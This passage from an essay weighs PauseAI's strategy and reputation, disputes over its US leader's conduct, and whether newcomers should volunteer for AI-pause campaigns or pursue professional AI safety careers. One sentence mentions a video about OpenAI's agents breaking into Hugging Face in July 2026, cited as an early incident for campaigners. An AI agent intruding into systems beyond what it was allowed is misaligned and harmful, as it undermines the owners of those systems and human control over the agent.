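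Neither study was about AI, and both involved groups that people could tell apart. Friends of the Earth has been well known in Britain for decades, while PauseAI is new and has a name very similar to Stop AI's. If people think the two are the same group, PauseAI is blamed for Stop AI's actions and doesn't benefit from the comparison. An earlier set of experiments, *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), found that extreme tactics reduced support for the movements that used them.

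PauseAI might also be the radical group itself, because its demand goes much further than what most AI policy organisations ask for. That could make their proposals look modest. However, the 2022 experiments found that tactics produced the effect, and PauseAI's tactics are legal and fairly ordinary. Those results give little reason to expect a peaceful chapter to make policy researchers look better or worse.

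### Elmore's attacks on allies

Dave Kasten, who works in AI safety, has a different complaint about PauseAI US. He says that Elmore repeatedly attacked him in public for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and that she claimed he was equivalent to a supporter of slavery. He also objects to her attacks on the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell and staff at ARI, a group that lobbies Congress on AI safety. Kasten says he asked both PauseAI organisations to oppose this behaviour and both refused. Even so, he has told some people that giving to PauseAI US makes sense for them.

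Elmore thinks it is wrong to work for the AI companies, and she regards her bluntness as justified disapproval of people who share responsibility for the danger. She organised in effective altruism for ten years and now believes many of its members depend on AI companies for jobs and status, which gives them a reason to dismiss a pause. She also thinks people who join a company to change it from within soon start making excuses for it. One of her employees also condemns working for these companies, including in sales and design, because staff in those roles could find work elsewhere.

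Someone can accept all of this and still object to how Elmore treats individuals. When she told effective altruists in a public post that she no longer wanted to try to convince them, a sympathetic reader warned that her tone pushed away people who were still undecided. She took this as a threat to withhold support and replied that PauseAI "doesn't need you". Another commenter then pointed out that the reader had worked with a member of Elmore's team on a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress, and was someone she might want to hire.

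Her style does attract some people. One commenter thought it appealed to those disillusioned with effective altruism, and another read her posts after seeing Kasten's complaint, liked many of them and considered donating. Nobody has counted how many supporters she gains or loses this way, but the losses may matter more. PauseAI Global's plan relies on policy organisations to draft a treaty and brief politicians, and Kasten says her attacks make it hard for people in the field to work with either PauseAI organisation.

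In their June funding appeal, PauseAI Global's leaders noted that PauseAI US was a separate organisation with a different approach. A commenter replied that people will credit or blame both organisations for what either one does, and that only a name change would stop this. When Kasten raised Elmore's conduct in the same discussion, PauseAI Global said its chief executive would answer after he returned from leave. Kasten said he would not fund PauseAI Global while it kept the shared name and failed to explain how close the two organisations had been at the start.

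PauseAI Global can't fairly be blamed for posts it has no power to delete. But it chooses how clearly to explain its relationship with PauseAI US, and it said little in public about the US leader's conduct until September 2026, when it disendorsed the US group's leadership. Because the groups share a name, a volunteer in Leeds or Melbourne may still have to answer for an American campaigner they have never met.

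### Looking unserious

Some people in AI safety think the protests themselves do damage. One critic called them juvenile stunts that make everyone in the field look less serious. He first said that protesters had called AI executives evil, but when challenged, he accepted that he might have misremembered and cited a video in which they chanted that OpenAI "sucks" and that Demis Hassabis was "reckless". Another commenter thought these chants were tame for a protest. Someone else agreed with the critic and compared PauseAI's volunteers to beginners who wander into a professional football match. PauseAI Global's leaders say they use protests to show how many people care, and that they try to make the protests look mainstream.

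Another critic argued that the protests had come too early because scientists did not yet agree about the danger, and compared them to a climate blockade in the mid-19th century. A PauseAI supporter thought a better comparison was the late 1980s, when climate scientists were starting to warn the US Senate. The objection is weaker now that researchers at the leading AI companies have publicly warned of extinction.

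The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence offers better evidence of a reputation problem, because it attracted far more support than PauseAI's similar one. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, wondered whether people agree with a pause but don't want to be associated with PauseAI. PauseAI Global's chief executive replied that some of the groups with larger followings had much more money or started with a famous founder. Those advantages could explain much of the difference, so the comparison doesn't show how much the protests put people off.

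### Capture by companies or parties

A movement might also build public pressure and then lose control of it. In one version of this argument, more skilled political actors take over the anger that PauseAI has organised. AI companies could set up a sham safety consortium, win a seat on the panel that approves research, and use it to block competitors while continuing their own work. The usual precedent is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created in 1887 to restrain the railroads and which, by some accounts, ended up protecting them. The person who passed on this argument did not think it was reason enough to stop campaigning.

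One reply is that even a captured regulator might slow the race more than no regulator, though that depends on whether the favoured companies use their protection to move faster. PauseAI Global's leaders rely on one clear demand, members who distrust the industry, and national chapters that monitor one another. In one small example of this monitoring, PauseAI Australia proposed guidelines for ethical investors at a meeting of national chapters, and a representative who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could use them for greenwashing.

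A problem in a volunteer's proposal is much easier to spot than a loophole in a treaty written by government lawyers. PauseAI Global leaves most policy drafting to other organisations, so protection against capture would depend largely on them. A chapter can still help by asking those organisations to explain any exemptions before it tells its members to support a bill.

The other danger is that the left adopts a pause as its cause and the right turns against it. garrison (2026) worries about this less than some funders do, arguing in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that support from one party doesn't hurt an issue that is already popular. For example, President Trump backed down on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular, and right-wing users praised Senator Bernie Sanders for opposing Flock surveillance cameras while still insulting him.

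Politicians sometimes give way to opponents, as in these examples, but dropping an unpopular policy is easier than accepting an international limit on a powerful industry. A formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, which neither party is likely to have on its own. A pause therefore needs Republican support more than most causes do, but the bill introduced in September 2026 came from Sanders and a progressive Democrat. Garrison also wants funding for right-wing groups that care about AI risk. Local groups in Republican districts could help build Republican support too, if their members are willing to keep their other politics out of meetings.

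## When does volunteering beat working towards a professional career?

Someone who trusts their local chapter still has to decide whether volunteering there is the best use of their time. PauseAI US asks local leaders for 5 to 10 hours a week, or about 250 to 500 hours a year, and most volunteers give less. A full-time job takes roughly 1,700 hours a year, so it takes between three and seven leaders to match one employee's hours. If PauseAI UK's 20 or so behind-the-scenes volunteers each gave three hours a month, they would give a total of 720 hours a year, about two-fifths of one full-time job.

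These totals are a poor measure of value, because volunteers and professionals can do different things. Twenty volunteers may live in twenty constituencies, so they can write to twenty MPs as voters, while a professional campaigner can write to only one as a voter. But twenty people with three hours a month each could hardly draft a treaty or work out how a country might cheat on it.

Some volunteer hours may also achieve far more than others. Will Petillo, who welcomes new members to PauseAI, told the podcast Into AI Safety in 2025 that one of the movement's lobbyists had asked American lawmakers what it would take for them to lead on AI. One answer was ten letters from constituents within a week, though without a firm promise. Petillo thinks a paragraph or two per letter is enough. Ten people could write those letters in the six hours that one PauseAI Australia volunteer spent on a first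 email. Recruiting is slower. Petillo messages people who join PauseAI's Discord server and tick a box saying they want to help, and about 5% reply.

Volunteers are unlikely to earn much. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* describes PauseAI Global's stipends as a small recognition of people's time. A stipend of €175 a month would come to about €4 to €8 an hour for someone working 5 to 10 hours a week.

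### Reasons to volunteer

Chapters accept almost anyone as a volunteer. Petillo contrasts PauseAI with research organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which want specialists. PauseAI US is a little more selective about local leaders. It has asked for people who know something about AI governance, but it also welcomes students with a few months of campus organising experience.

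Paid jobs are harder to get. The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, says so many people want to do AI safety research that organisations can be very selective, and that newcomers with experience in other fields feel they have to change to fit in. In 2025, a writer who favours protest reported that even people with relevant credentials were struggling to find work in the field. Neither says how many people apply for each job, which is what a newcomer most needs to know.

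The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) lists programmes that pay people from outside the field or cover their costs, and most don't require a PhD or published research in machine learning. But programmes usually run only once or twice a year with short application windows, and by October many of the winter ones had closed. Someone who has missed a deadline could volunteer in a PauseAI chapter while they wait, using only their evenings.

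The best argument for volunteering may be that so few people do it. A maths teacher who helped found PauseAI Australia accepts that 50 people close to politicians would achieve far more than him. But as far as he can tell, those 50 people aren't talking to Australian politicians about AI, so his own emails and meetings are better than nothing. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may not get what it wants without a broader base of support.

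### PauseAI's advice to newcomers

In *Take action*, PauseAI Global tells people who are just starting in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what humans intend, to consider campaigning for a pause instead, unless they are extremely skilled or have had an important new idea. It argues that without a pause, a beginner won't have time to become useful. It asks established researchers to speak publicly and sign calls for a pause.

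Campaigners are short of time too. PauseAI Global's leaders allow two or three years for reaching critical mass, and some people could get a research post within that time.

The 2025 writer made a similar argument about policy research. He said hundreds of skilled people already do it, and a newcomer may at best contribute to a small amendment to a policy that nobody has put into practice. He also argued that AI will speed up the research but won't protest. He cited the philosopher Peter Singer, who said that if he were in his twenties today he might become a full-time campaigner, because many good people now work in practical ethics. His model was the campaign against landmines, which led to a treaty in 1997.

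One commenter questioned whether the policies are ready, since technical methods for governing AI still need a lot of work. This is a serious objection for a movement that wants a treaty with inspections. Another commenter said that protests rarely succeed, and that AI campaigners had no early disasters and lacked the sympathetic victims that the landmine campaign had. A third agreed that the field does too much research, but wanted more advocacy in general rather than protests in particular.

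The landmine comparison has another weakness. Other countries could still get rid of their own mines even though the United States, China and Russia never joined that treaty, but a pause without the United States and China would stop very little AI development.

### Reasons to try for a job first

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) calls it "fantastic" if someone can switch to working on the problem full time, but accepts that most people can't. Wiblin, who works for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggests seven projects for people who can't change jobs. The first three are sharing their worries with friends and colleagues, speaking up on social media, and contacting elected representatives by letter, by phone and in person.

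People can do all of these without a local group, but a group makes the third much easier. PauseAI Australia's volunteers will even meet an MP on behalf of a constituent who doesn't feel up to it. Wiblin also thinks ordinary people can show politicians what the public believes, which professionals can't do because there are too few of them. One of the videos he suggests sending to friends is about how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, so campaigners now have at least one early incident to cite.

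Professionals have the advantage when the work needs expertise or access. One critic of AI protests pointed to nuclear strategy, where a few analysts at places like the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had a lot of influence. He thought activism worked best against plain political oppression and much less well on complicated technical questions. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK replied that experts had made careful arguments about pandemics before Covid and governments had failed to act on them. Both examples are selective, but Miller's example shows that expertise can have little effect if politicians have no reason to listen.

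PauseAI Global's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, concedes that influencing a few senior officials, when it works, achieves more than lobbying lower down. But he thinks it is very hard to do, and that the AI industry has already spent far more on it than campaigners could. Volunteers depend on professional research. When a technical researcher said they would rather stick to research than campaign, a PauseAI Australia volunteer answered that the chapter's meetings with politicians couldn't work without that kind of research.

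Campaigning can also be a career. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists AI safety advocacy as a career path, alongside technical research and policy.

### How good do the odds of a job have to be?

As a simplified example, suppose someone has 375 spare hours a year, in the middle of the range PauseAI US asks for. They can volunteer every year, or spend the first year training and applying for jobs. If they get a job, they work 1,700 hours a year and don't volunteer. Otherwise, they volunteer from the second year on.

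Someone else might have taken the job, so only the difference between the two hires counts. The table uses invented inputs to show the chance of getting a job at which volunteering and working towards a career would do equal good.

| What hiring this person adds | Value of a paid hour | Chance needed with five years left | Chance needed with two years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more than the next applicant | 1 volunteer hour | No chance is enough | No chance is enough |
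| 20% more than the next applicant | 3 volunteer hours | 15% | 58% |
| Everything, as the post would stay empty | 1 volunteer hour | 7% | 28% |
| Everything, as the post would stay empty | 3 volunteer hours | 2% | 8% |

If there are five years left to influence AI, it is usually worth spending a year of evenings applying for a professional job, even for someone who will probably fail. If there are only two, it is worth it for an ordinary applicant to a popular post only if they have a better than even chance of getting it. This gives some support to PauseAI Global's advice, but only for people who think time is that short and who have no rare skill to offer.

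The example also assumes that nobody else would do the volunteer's work. That is more plausible where no constituent has ever contacted an office about AI than in London, where a new volunteer joins an established chapter. And the example leaves out what the rejected applicant does next, which may also be useful to the field.

### Volunteers' own accounts

The teacher has no technical skills and no money to donate, so he gives up little by volunteering. He thinks lobbying is probably the most useful thing he can do, and says he is changing some politicians' minds, though far too slowly. The volunteer who spent six hours on a first email has kept his job in IT automation. He feels that neither his temperament nor his skills suit advocacy, and he finds its results much vaguer than the ones he measures at work. He continues because so few other people are doing it.

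The developer who quit his job in March 2026 took a bigger risk. He says he could not have worked in AI safety. He considered looking for a well-paid job so he could donate, but decided he was unlikely to find one, partly because AI was replacing software developers. He volunteers without a salary and doesn't say how long he can afford to.

Fournes probably gave up the most. After about ten years in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, he took six months to decide where he could do the most good. He then worked unpaid for two years, mostly building PauseAI France. A commenter from CeSIA praised his contributions to debate on YouTube and credited PauseAI with publicly challenging a prominent French sceptic in a way that an organisation like CeSIA would have found difficult. Fournes's career probably helped, since he could argue about the technology with people who had built it. His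 case suggests that someone can develop professional expertise first and bring it to a chapter later, and that the expertise makes the volunteering more useful.

Petillo, a former video game programmer, tried both routes. He used a game engine to build a tool for testing whether AI algorithms behave safely, but came to think that government policy and money determine which technical ideas companies use. He was also finding it hard to concentrate on code and preferred working with people. Both reasons favoured advocacy, which made the decision easy for him. Someone who prefers coding to phone calls might read the same arguments and reasonably choose research.

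All these accounts come from people who stayed, and most appeared in discussion of a PauseAI Global fundraising appeal. People who gave up after one bad meeting are less likely to write about it.

### What chapter work does to a CV

Fournes's years of volunteering led to a paid job running PauseAI Global, but the movement has few paid jobs and struggled to fund them in 2026. Petillo was still volunteering, at close to full-time hours, when he was interviewed. PauseAI US runs a summer internship for volunteers, with regular workshops, that fits around the academic year. It offers a more limited way to find out whether the work suits someone.

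A grassroots group that can pay a leader may want someone who has run campaigns before. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, in January 2026. Jon Warnow, who had co-founded the climate group 350.org and worked on congressional and presidential campaigns, took over as executive director in August. Gates had a different employer by November, so starting a campaign group doesn't seem to have stopped them from finding another job, though one case is very weak evidence.

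There is no good evidence on whether governments or AI companies turn down former PauseAI volunteers. An AI company would probably sometimes mind that an applicant had protested outside its office. But PauseAI Global asks people who work in AI not to build towards superintelligence, so a committed member would refuse many jobs at AI companies anyway. Some government jobs require staff to keep out of political controversy, and a recruiter can easily find a speech that an applicant gave at a rally.

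Petillo divides a chapter's work into lobbying, public outreach and keeping the organisation running. Much of this work is less visible than the outreach. Someone who hopes to join the civil service could train new volunteers or help with logistics, which would leave much less evidence of their activism for a future employer to find.

### Other groups that want volunteers

Humans in Control resembles PauseAI. It wants an international agreement not to build AI that people can't control, and its paid staff train volunteers who then lead their own teams. It asks for people who can give time regularly and run a project, especially students, parents and people in small towns. Volunteers give presentations, and will increasingly question candidates in the states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries.

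Humans in Control's near-term goal is for the next president to act in early 2029. An American who expects very powerful AI to arrive later than that might prefer Humans in Control to a PauseAI group, because primary candidates have an obvious reason to listen to voters in the states where it organises. Someone who expects very powerful AI sooner probably shouldn't wait for an election. Gates now thinks the chance to slow AI down will probably be brief, and points out that grassroots work takes time. Humans in Control warns that its in-person groups may grow too slowly to matter in 2028, and is also building remote programmes.

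It also accepts donations from ordinary employees of the leading AI companies, but not from their founders or top executives. A volunteer who has friends at those companies, or hopes to work at one, may be more comfortable there than in PauseAI US, whose leader condemns such jobs.

ControlAI relies more on professionals than PauseAI does. Its staff brief politicians, and Fournes estimates its budget at about ten times PauseAI Global's. Volunteers don't necessarily have to choose between the two. In Germany, PauseAI's main lobbyist works closely with ControlAI, and both attended an event at the German parliament in June 2026. The Australian teacher also works with people from ControlAI.

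People with only a few minutes can sign a statement. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by online video creators, collects signatures for a global slowdown. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then spread the word, such as by talking over dinner or ringing bells across a city at eight each evening. Firebell was still a draft plan in November, and Grace was asking readers whether they would join.
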